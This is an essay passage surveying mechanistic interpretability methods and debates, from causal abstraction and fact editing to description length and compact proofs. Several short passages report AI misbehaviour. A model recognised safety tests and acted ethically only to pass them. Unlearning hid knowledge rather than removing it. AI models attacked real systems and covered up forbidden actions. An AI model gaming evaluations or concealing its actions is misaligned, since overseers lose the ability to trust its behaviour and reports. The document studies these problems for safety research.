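Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that Jain and Wallace had separated the attention weights from the part of the network that computes them, and that nobody had shown that any trained network would produce the substitute weights. They added that attention might provide one explanation of an output, even if not the only one.

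So Wiegreffe and Pinter trained whole networks to make similar predictions with different attention. They succeeded, but the differences were smaller. The new attention weights also seemed less informative. When used to guide a simpler classifier of film reviews, they gave a score of 0.70 out of 1, compared with 0.905 for the original weights. On medical records about anaemia, though, both sets of weights did equally well. Wiegreffe and Pinter also found that attention hardly mattered for some tasks. Forcing a classifier of news articles to give every word equal attention lowered its score only from 0.964 to 0.960, so altered attention unsurprisingly had little effect there.

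Jain and Wallace's intervention would probably fail the matching requirement, but it is still evidence against assuming, without a test, that a highlighted word caused an output.

### Swapping one sum for another

Causal abstraction is a more careful way to test what a network computes. Atticus Geiger, Hanson Lu, Thomas Icard and Christopher Potts described it in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021). A researcher writes down a simple algorithm, decides which activations correspond to each of its steps, and checks whether changing a step has the same effect as changing the corresponding activations.

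Suppose a network adds three numbers, and a researcher thinks it adds the first two and then adds the third to the result. The researcher runs it on 1 + 2 + 3 and on 4 + 5 + 6, then repeats the first run, replacing the activations that supposedly hold the sum of the first two numbers with those from the second run. If the hypothesis is right, the network now adds 9 and 3, and outputs 12 instead of 6.

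One success is weak evidence, however. The output would also be 12 if the copied activations held the sum of the *last* two numbers, because 1 + 11 is 12 as well. Taking the activations from 4 + 5 + 9 instead separates these two possibilities:

| What the copied activations hold | Output when copied from 4 + 5 + 6 | Output when copied from 4 + 5 + 9 |
|---|---|---|
| The sum of the first two numbers | 12 | 12 |
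| The first two numbers, not yet added | 12 | 12 |
| The sum of the last two numbers | 12 | 15 |
| The total | 15 | 18 |
| Nothing that the network uses | 6 | 6 |

Researchers therefore try many pairs of inputs and calculate the interchange intervention accuracy:

accuracy = (pairs where the altered network and the altered algorithm give the same output) / (all pairs tried)

A score of 1 means the algorithm correctly predicted the result of every swap. The test is also less artificial than inventing attention weights, because the copied activations come from a real run. But it can't distinguish between the first two rows of the table, however many pairs are tested. To tell them apart, the researcher could check whether the activations are the same for 4 + 5 and 3 + 6, as they should be if they hold only the sum.

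The result also depends on how the researcher matches activations to steps. A network might spread the first sum over many neurons, so later versions of the method search for a suitable combination of them. Most researchers allow only linear combinations, but the definition of causal abstraction does not require this.

In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025), Denis Sutter and colleagues proved that without that limit, a researcher can match any network to any algorithm under fairly mild assumptions. If a layer's activations differ for every input, a complicated enough mapping can recover the input from them, carry out the algorithm itself, and convert the answer into activations that produce the right output. Sutter and colleagues demonstrated this on language models with random weights, which could not complete sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink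 to". The mappings still reached 100% accuracy on this task.

The usual, linear version of the test can still be informative, but a high score supports an algorithm only if there is some reason to think the network stores information in the way the mapping assumes. Running the same search on a random network, as Méloux and colleagues recommend for other methods, would give some idea of how much the mapping contributes to the score.

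### Changing a fact without finding it

An intervention can also work for reasons that have little to do with the explanation behind it. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), Kevin Meng and colleagues used causal tracing to find where a language model stores facts. They ran the model on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and recorded its activations. Then they ran it again with random noise added to the name, which made the model less likely to answer "Seattle". They repeated the noisy run many times, restoring one of the recorded activations each time, to see which ones made "Seattle" more likely again. Within the feed-forward layers, which contain the model's neurons, the strongest effects came from restoring activations in the middle of the network, at the last word of the name.

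Meng and colleagues then developed ROME, an editing method that changes the weights of one such layer. They used it to make a model answer prompts as if the Eiffel Tower were in Rome. The edits usually carried over to rephrased prompts and left most other facts unchanged. This looked like good evidence that they had found where the model stored facts.

Peter Hase and colleagues tested that inference in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023). For facts that the model GPT-J already knew, they measured how strongly causal tracing pointed to each layer. They also used ROME to edit each fact at different layers and recorded how well each edit worked. If tracing shows where to edit, edits should work better at the layers it points to.

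The tracing results hardly predicted whether an edit would succeed. Knowing which layer was edited accounted for 94.7% of the variation in success. The tracing results accounted for 1.6% on their own, and adding them to the choice of layer raised the total only to 94.8%. Some layers were better for editing, whatever the fact. Hase and colleagues also tried other kinds of edit, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Tracing helped most when the task was to make the model recall a fact despite noise in the prompt, which closely resembles the tracing experiment, but even then it added only about 3 percentage points.

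These results show that a successful edit is poor evidence that causal tracing has found where the information passes during a normal run, though causal tracing could still be right. Similarly, an engineer could get the refused applicant a loan by changing the constant in the invented lender's score from 20 to 5. But the constant is the same for everyone, so it doesn't explain why this applicant did worse than the neighbour with smaller debts.

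A fact may also be readable in a network without having a single location. Shone and Dunlap report that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, most of which represent concepts related to the fact.

Steering, which changes behaviour by adding or subtracting a pattern of activations, raises the opposite problem, that a feature may have a plausible description and still have no effect. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), Purvi Goel and colleagues describe two features that both seemed to represent green. When they asked a model for the colour of grass, suppressing one feature changed the answer to "Red", while suppressing the other did nothing. The second feature fed into parts of the model that handle colour codes, and suppressing it did change the answer when they asked for the code for green.

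Goel and colleagues then had Claude guess which of several similar features would steer a model. They scored the guesses from 0 (the right feature always ranked first) to 1 (always ranked last), so random guessing would score about 0.5. Claude scored 0.457 when it saw only the text that activated each feature, and improved to 0.355 when it also saw which words each feature promoted and which later features it connected to. This preliminary test covered ten groups of features, but it suggests that people need to know what a feature connects to, as well as what activates it, before they can expect to use it for control.

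Even when an intervention has the desired effect, it may not have done what people think. Developers use "unlearning" methods to remove dangerous knowledge, such as how to hack, from a model. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead. A developer who looked only at the model's answers would think the unlearning had worked, but anyone who found a way around the method could recover the knowledge.

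### Putting usefulness first

Some researchers accept that we can have control without explanation, or the reverse, and they prefer control. Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argue for this in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025). They doubt that anyone could explain such large models briefly. They also compare networks to the weather, another complex system, which meteorologists forecast without following each molecule. From interpretability's record, they cite a DeepMind team that spent months finding the parts of Chinchilla, a large model, that handled one task. The team's explanation held up less well when the format of the task changed slightly.

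Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer representation engineering, which starts from patterns across many neurons. A researcher might run a model on prompts that call for honest answers and prompts that call for dishonest ones, and find the typical difference between the activations. They can then watch for that difference, or add it to the activations to make the model more honest. Hendrycks and Hiscott say that such methods have also made models more resistant to attack and got them to unlearn dangerous concepts. Shone and Dunlap's findings are a reason to check inside the model before accepting claims of unlearning.

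Williams and colleagues deny that a network has one real level, and they also reject the charge that mechanistic research must be reductionist. Kästner and Crook count representation engineering as a kind of mechanistic interpretability. These positions answer the general objection to looking for mechanisms, but not the complaint that researchers have put a lot of work into small parts of networks for little practical benefit.

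Three months later, Potts (2025), one of the developers of causal abstraction, replied to that complaint in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*. He argues that neural networks should be easier to understand than living things because people built them, and biologists haven't given up on understanding living things. He also lists cases where analysis led to better models. For example, the discovery of induction heads, parts of a network that continue patterns from earlier in a text, helped researchers design other kinds of language model.

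Potts concedes much more on safety. When OpenAI's GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic in 2025, people noticed from its behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the training and the instructions. As far as the public knew, no one had used a circuit to find or fix the problem. Potts writes that if his livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, he would rely mainly on adversarial testing for now, but would also invest in interpretability because he expects such tests to fail eventually.

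Anthropic ran into this kind of failure later that year. When it tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour had fallen to 0%, but the model had become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them. When researchers subtracted a pattern of activations associated with noticing a test, the rate rose to about 8%. They could do this without a full account of how Claude recognises tests, but they had to be right about what the pattern represented, since subtracting something else might also have made Claude behave worse.

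Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, use this case to explain why their team at Google DeepMind no longer aims for the complete reverse engineering that Olah had hoped for. The team now chooses a "proxy task", a measurable task that stands in for a real goal. Success on a good proxy task should make researchers more confident that they are getting closer to the real goal.

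Their experience with sparse autoencoders was a large part of the reason. The team spent much of 2024 on them, and mostly measured how accurately an autoencoder could rebuild a model's activations from a few features. The scores improved, but it was hard to say what an improvement meant. The team learned more from practical tasks. They had predicted that a classifier built on a few readable features would cope better with unfamiliar text, and they were mostly wrong. Hendrycks and Hiscott cite a similar result, in which sparse autoencoders did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent. The autoencoders also did poorly at unlearning, and in the Sonnet 4.5 case they were no better than ordinary steering. They were more useful when researchers didn't know what to look for. For example, they helped uncover a goal that other researchers had hidden in a model. Nanda and colleagues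 concluded that someone with a definite question should usually build a dataset to answer it.

A proxy task can mislead too. For example, a lie detector that only detects when a model openly admits to lying could do very well on a benchmark and miss every careful liar. A task can also test understanding directly, as when researchers have to discover a model's hidden goal without being told it. So the pragmatic approach doesn't have to replace explanation with control, but it requires evidence that an explanation is useful.

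Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, objected to the planning behind this approach in a comment on the post, arguing that asking how work will have an impact, especially within ten years, steers people away from the most important science. He pointed out that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world, least of all before they had the theories. Nanda and colleagues leave room for curiosity, but they want researchers to explore for a fixed period and then show that their findings help with some task. Ngo is probably right that this would cut short some valuable work. But he chose examples of curiosity that succeeded, and they don't help a team tell whether its own research is succeeding. Nanda and colleagues say they learned little in their first six months or so about whether sparse autoencoders could do what they hoped.

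Anthropic's interpretability team announced a similar change on 3 December 2026. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team used to focus on fully understanding how networks work, and now gives more attention to safety research that could help immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so people learn less from reading what they write. Another is that Claude and other AI models have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Lindsey says that investigations of these incidents often depend on what the model was "thinking" when it acted. Steering might prevent further incidents, but it wouldn't show investigators what the model was "thinking".

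## Is understanding a matter of short and well-made explanations?

Investigators who want to know what a model was "thinking" need an account far shorter than a printout of its activations. Minimum description length, an idea from information theory, measures in bits both how long an explanation is and how much it leaves out:

total = bits to state the explanation + bits to state what it leaves unexplained

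The best explanation is the one with the smallest total length, counting both the explanation itself and a list of everything it fails to cover. A vague explanation is short but leaves a lot to list.

Addition modulo 113 works like a clock with 113 hours, numbered 0 to 112. On this clock 55 + 71 is 13, because 126 is 13 more than 113. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 pairs of numbers to add. Each answer is one of 113 numbers, which takes log₂ 113 ≈ 6.82 bits to state, so a full table of answers takes about 87,000 bits. A rule written in a programming language, at 8 bits per character, is far shorter. Even the incomplete rule "a+b" roughly halves the total, because it is right for the 6,441 sums that don't go past 112 and only the other answers need to be listed.

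| Explanation | Bits to state it | Bits for the remaining answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 87,087 | about 87,000 |
| a+b | 24 | 43,158 | about 43,000 |
| (a+b)%113 | 72 | 0 | 72 |

### One rule, several methods

The last rule predicts every answer of a network that has learned this task perfectly, but it doesn't describe how the network gets them. Neel Nanda and colleagues trained such a network in 2023 and worked out its method, which Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, explain step by step. At first the network only memorised its training examples. Much later in training it began to get new sums right as well. By then it was converting each number into an angle, with 113 as a full circle, and adding the angles. Its score for each possible answer c was roughly a sum of waves:

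score(c) = Σ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

The sum runs over five frequencies k. Every wave reaches its maximum of 1 at the right answer, but a single wave gives some wrong answers nearly the same score. Suppose the right answer is 13. With k = 1, the wrong answer 14 scores 0.998. With k = 30, the score for 14 drops to −0.10, but 62 scores 0.998. Adding these two waves gives 2 for 13, 0.90 for 14 and 0.08 for 62, so the right answer stands out.

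Ziqian Zhong and colleagues found a second method in 2023, in other networks trained on the same kind of sum. It uses the midpoint between two points on the circle instead of adding their angles. The same 72-bit rule predicts the answers of both kinds of network, but an engineer could not use the rule to find out what happens when one frequency is deleted.

In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) distinguish two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also match the network's activations. They also argue that compression is not enough for understanding, since zipping a file doesn't help anyone understand it.

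### Understanding the recipe instead

The procedure that produced a trained network might have a short description even if the network itself does not. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, point out that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects. Students can learn what those lines do. The millions of weights that training produces are much harder to describe, because most of the information in them comes from the world.

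Lillicrap and Kording compare tic-tac-toe with Go. Three rules are enough to make a player unbeatable at tic-tac-toe, even though 255,168 games are possible. Nobody has found a comparable set of rules for Go, and any short list leaves out a lot that would improve a player's game. Everyday knowledge is even harder to compress. Adults know that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that clowns often hold them, and these facts don't follow from any general principle.

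They also suggest that programmers could use a good description of a trained network to write a powerful network directly, without training. Olah's colleagues have done this only for a curve detector, one small part of one network.

The training code is short partly because it leaves out the data. Two lenders could run the same code on different past loans and get networks that treat the same applicant differently. Someone who knew only the code couldn't explain either decision.

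But there is more to know about training than its code. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) argue that a mathematical theory of training is emerging, which they call learning mechanics. It aims to predict overall quantities, such as how performance changes with size, rather than the role of each weight. One success concerns the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. The best rate normally changes as engineers make a network wider. Theorists worked out how to rescale the network so that the best rate stays nearly constant, so engineers can now find it on a small network and use it on a large one.

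Simon and colleagues expect learning mechanics to be too low-level to answer questions about meaning by itself. They want it to support mechanistic interpretability as physics supports biology. They also list as an open question whether training generally favours simple functions in some precise sense. This matters a great deal for short explanations, because if it does, researchers have a reason to expect trained networks to be simpler than they look.

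### Can terabytes become a paragraph?

Hendrycks and Hiscott, in their AI Frontiers essay, think the size of modern models makes a short explanation unlikely. An advanced model's weights fill terabytes, while an explanation a person can keep in mind is about a paragraph, or less than a kilobyte. They argue that if such a paragraph existed, engineers could probably have built a far smaller model instead. A summary might still capture the main patterns, but it would lose the edge cases, where no simple rule works and many of the risks are.

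A large network can have a short explanation, because networks can use a lot of weights to compute something simple, as they do for modular addition. Size is better evidence against a short explanation when the network stores facts. A model that can name the designer of every famous bridge has to store each name somehow, and an explanation that covers all its answers can't be much shorter than the list of bridges and designers.

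Ayonrinde and Jaburi propose a more hopeful conjecture, the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. In its strong form, people can understand everything important to the behaviour of an intelligent system, if the system falls within some class of complexity. In its weak form, they can understand most of what is important. The principle would fail if networks relied heavily on "alien concepts" that could not be explained to people. Ayonrinde and Jaburi don't argue that the principle is true, and they leave the class of complexity for others to define. But they argue that mechanistic interpretability can't succeed if even the weak form is false.

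The conjecture and the argument from size conflict less than they seem to. Ayonrinde and Jaburi allow people plenty of time, memory aids and other tools, so the explanation could fill many volumes. Even if Hendrycks and Hiscott are right that no paragraph could explain a model, people might still come to understand it one piece at a time. But the weak principle doesn't help with edge cases, because someone could understand most of a model's behaviour and still miss the rare cases where it does harm.

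Beckmann and Queloz give a reason to expect a large number of pieces. They ask what language models understand and conclude that models have internal structures that work like some kinds of human understanding, such as having a concept or grasping a principle. But they describe these models as having a "motley mix of mechanisms" that run in parallel. When Claude 3.5 adds 36 and 59, one mechanism estimates the total at about 92, another computes that the last digit is 5, and a third computes that the last two digits are 95. In logic puzzles, a model may have a circuit that handles the form of an argument correctly, while other mechanisms respond to how believable the premises are and outweigh it.

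Parallel mechanisms don't rule out a short explanation. The five waves in modular addition also run in parallel, and one formula covers them all. A collection of unrelated tricks takes more bits to explain, because each trick needs its own description, and so does the way they combine.

It may be possible to separate a model's general methods from what it has memorised. Beckmann and Queloz cite an experiment in which Merullo and colleagues removed the parts of a model whose weights barely affect its average performance, apparently because few inputs use them. This suppressed the model's ability to recite training text and answer questions from memory, but largely preserved more general abilities such as logical reasoning. Researchers might then find a short account of the general part and accept a long list for the memorised part, which is the same division that minimum description length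 makes.

### Counting bits in sparse autoencoders

Researchers usually prefer a sparse autoencoder that uses few features at a time. This can mislead them, because a feature from a larger dictionary takes more bits to name. Picking one feature out of 1,000 takes about 10 bits, and one out of a million takes about 20. An autoencoder that describes some activations with 50 features from the smaller dictionary needs about 500 bits to name them. One that describes the same activations with 30 features from the larger dictionary looks simpler but needs about 600.

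In 2024 Kola Ayonrinde, Michael Pearce and Lee Sharkey proposed judging autoencoders by description length. Ayonrinde and Jaburi write in *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) that this gives researchers a principled way to choose the dictionary size, avoids unwanted splitting of one feature into several, and makes the explanation unique.

Even a unique shortest description may not be the one the network uses. Some features help to rebuild the activations but have little effect on the network's output. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, also note that sparse autoencoders don't yield a unique way of dividing up a model's activity. When researchers train several autoencoders separately, the individual features may differ while the broader regions of activation space they occupy stay the same. An explanation in terms of those regions would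 then be more trustworthy than one in terms of single features.

### Two explanations of one network

Researchers can disagree about a whole method as well as its parts. There are 120 ways to rearrange five objects, and doing any two in a row has the same result as doing one of the 120. Mathematicians call a system like this a group. A network can learn to combine rearrangements much as other networks learned to add on a clock.

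In *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), Chughtai, Chan and Nanda concluded that such networks represent each element of a group as a matrix, or grid of numbers, multiply the matrices, and convert the result back into an element. In 2024, Dashiell Stander and colleagues studied the same task and kind of network and concluded that the network relies on cosets, which are equal-sized blocks of the group. One coset contains the 24 rearrangements that move the first object to third place. Ayonrinde and Jaburi regard the two mechanisms as inconsistent, and ask on what grounds anyone could choose between them.

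Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found a structure that both teams had missed. For rearrangements of five objects, the main matrices shuffle five evenly spaced points in four-dimensional space. These points connect the two accounts, because all 24 rearrangements in a block like the one above send a given point to the same place. The network's score for a candidate answer z, given the rearrangements x and y, depends approximately on x⁻¹zy⁻¹ alone, where ⁻¹ means undoing a rearrangement. If z is correct, x⁻¹zy⁻¹ leaves every object where it started.

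### Explanatory virtues

Ayonrinde and Jaburi wanted general grounds for such choices. They first set four conditions that any explanation in mechanistic interpretability must meet:

- It is about the network itself, not the software around it.
- It refers to real things inside the network.
- It traces causes step by step, without gaps.
- It makes predictions that could turn out false.

The second condition excludes surrogates such as LIME's by definition, because their weighted sums don't correspond to anything inside the network. This is a fair way to define one field, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that other kinds of interpretability are useful. But it doesn't answer Fleisher's argument that an idealised model can still give understanding. The four conditions also admit some poor explanations, such as a complete record of the network's calculations for one input.

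Ayonrinde and Jaburi collected "explanatory virtues" to rank the explanations that remain. These are properties that they think make an explanation more likely to be true, and they come from four sources. Bayesian philosophers ask how probable an explanation makes the evidence. The historian of science Thomas Kuhn listed virtues including consistency, simplicity and success with new observations. The physicist David Deutsch wants explanations that are hard to vary, meaning that nobody can easily adjust them to fit whatever is observed. Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim held that scientific explanations depend on general laws.

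Several of the virtues have formulas. For an explanation E and observations x₁ to xₙ,

accuracy(E) = P(x₁, …, xₙ | E)

co-explanation(E) = log [P(x₁, …, xₙ | E) / (P(x₁ | E) × … × P(xₙ | E))]

Accuracy is the probability of the observations if the explanation E is true. Co-explanation measures how much better E accounts for them together than one at a time. Suppose someone knows only that order doesn't matter in addition modulo 113. They can't predict 55 + 71 or 71 + 55, but they know the two answers are the same. For this pair, co-explanation is log₂ 113, or about 6.8 bits.

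The formula gives the full rule and the full table of answers the same co-explanation, zero, although co-explanation should be higher for one rule than for 12,769 separate facts. The rule scores zero because it makes every answer certain, and log 1 is zero.

An explanation counts as hard to vary if no small edit would increase

log accuracy(E) − k(E)

where k(E) is the explanation's complexity. Measured in bits, this is description length with the sign reversed: the first term is the cost of what E leaves unexplained, and the second is the cost of E.

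An explanation's complexity depends on the language it is written in. Switching from one general-purpose programming language to another changes the length of the shortest program by at most a fixed amount. That difference hardly matters when the choice is between 72 bits and 87,000. But it could easily determine which is simpler, an explanation in terms of matrices or one in terms of cosets, since both are short and each is shorter for people who already know its vocabulary. Ayonrinde and Jaburi measure length relative to a background theory, and say the right measure of simplicity for interpretability is still an open question.

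They then used the virtues to judge four methods. Clustering, the simplest, groups inputs or activations and treats the members of each group alike.

| Method | Main strengths, according to Ayonrinde and Jaburi | Main weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Clustering | Testable, and as simple as the researcher likes | Gives no causal steps |
| Sparse autoencoders | Testable on new data; one dictionary covers many activations | Easy to vary; some features barely affect the output |
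| Circuits | Testable by intervention | Researchers study each circuit separately and find few general laws |
| Compact proofs | Reward accuracy and simplicity directly | Nobody knows how to use them on large models |

These ratings are informed opinions. Ayonrinde and Jaburi applied a written rubric, with grades such as "weakly virtuous", and other researchers might grade differently. Jaburi had also worked on compact proofs with Wu, so one of the two judges had helped develop the method that received the highest marks. Compact proofs are awkward to compare with the other three methods because they only evaluate explanations that people have found in other ways.

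### Turning an explanation into a proof

The case for compact proofs doesn't depend on those ratings. Researchers write a program that takes a network's weights and an explanation of them, and calculates a lower bound on the network's accuracy. The bound must hold even if the explanation is false, so a bad explanation can make the bound weak or slow to calculate, but not wrong.

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tried this on 151 small networks that pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The networks do it by paying much more attention to larger numbers, about 3.4 times as much for each step up, and copying what they attend to. Gross and colleagues wrote proofs that used more or less of this explanation:

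| Proof | What it uses | Calculations | Average guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | Nothing; it tries all 16.8 million inputs | about 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Cubic | The network's division into three paths | about 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | More detail about how the paths work | about 2²¹ | 70.2% |

The cubic proof takes about four million times less computation than brute force, and its guarantee is less than five percentage points weaker. This is good evidence that the explanation captures most of what these networks do. The sub-cubic proof takes even less computation, but its guarantee is much weaker. When the explanation doesn't account for a small irregularity in the weights, the proof has to assume that the irregularity does as much damage as possible. These worst cases add up quickly, even if the irregularities are harmless in practice. A weak guarantee can therefore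 mean that the explanation is wrong, or only that the weights have small irregularities it doesn't account for.

Wu and colleagues used the same approach on the dispute over groups. With their explanation, they could guarantee at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks they trained, three times faster than by brute force. With only the earlier explanations, they couldn't guarantee anything useful. This result favours their account over both of its rivals, at least for those networks. It gives little evidence about the other 55%, and the threefold speedup is much smaller than the one Gross and colleagues achieved.

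Proofs like these also need an exact statement of what the network should do. Such a statement is easy to write for tasks like picking the largest number or combining rearrangements, but not for a goal like fairness in lending. A proof that a network is fair 95% of the time would first need an exact definition of fairness.
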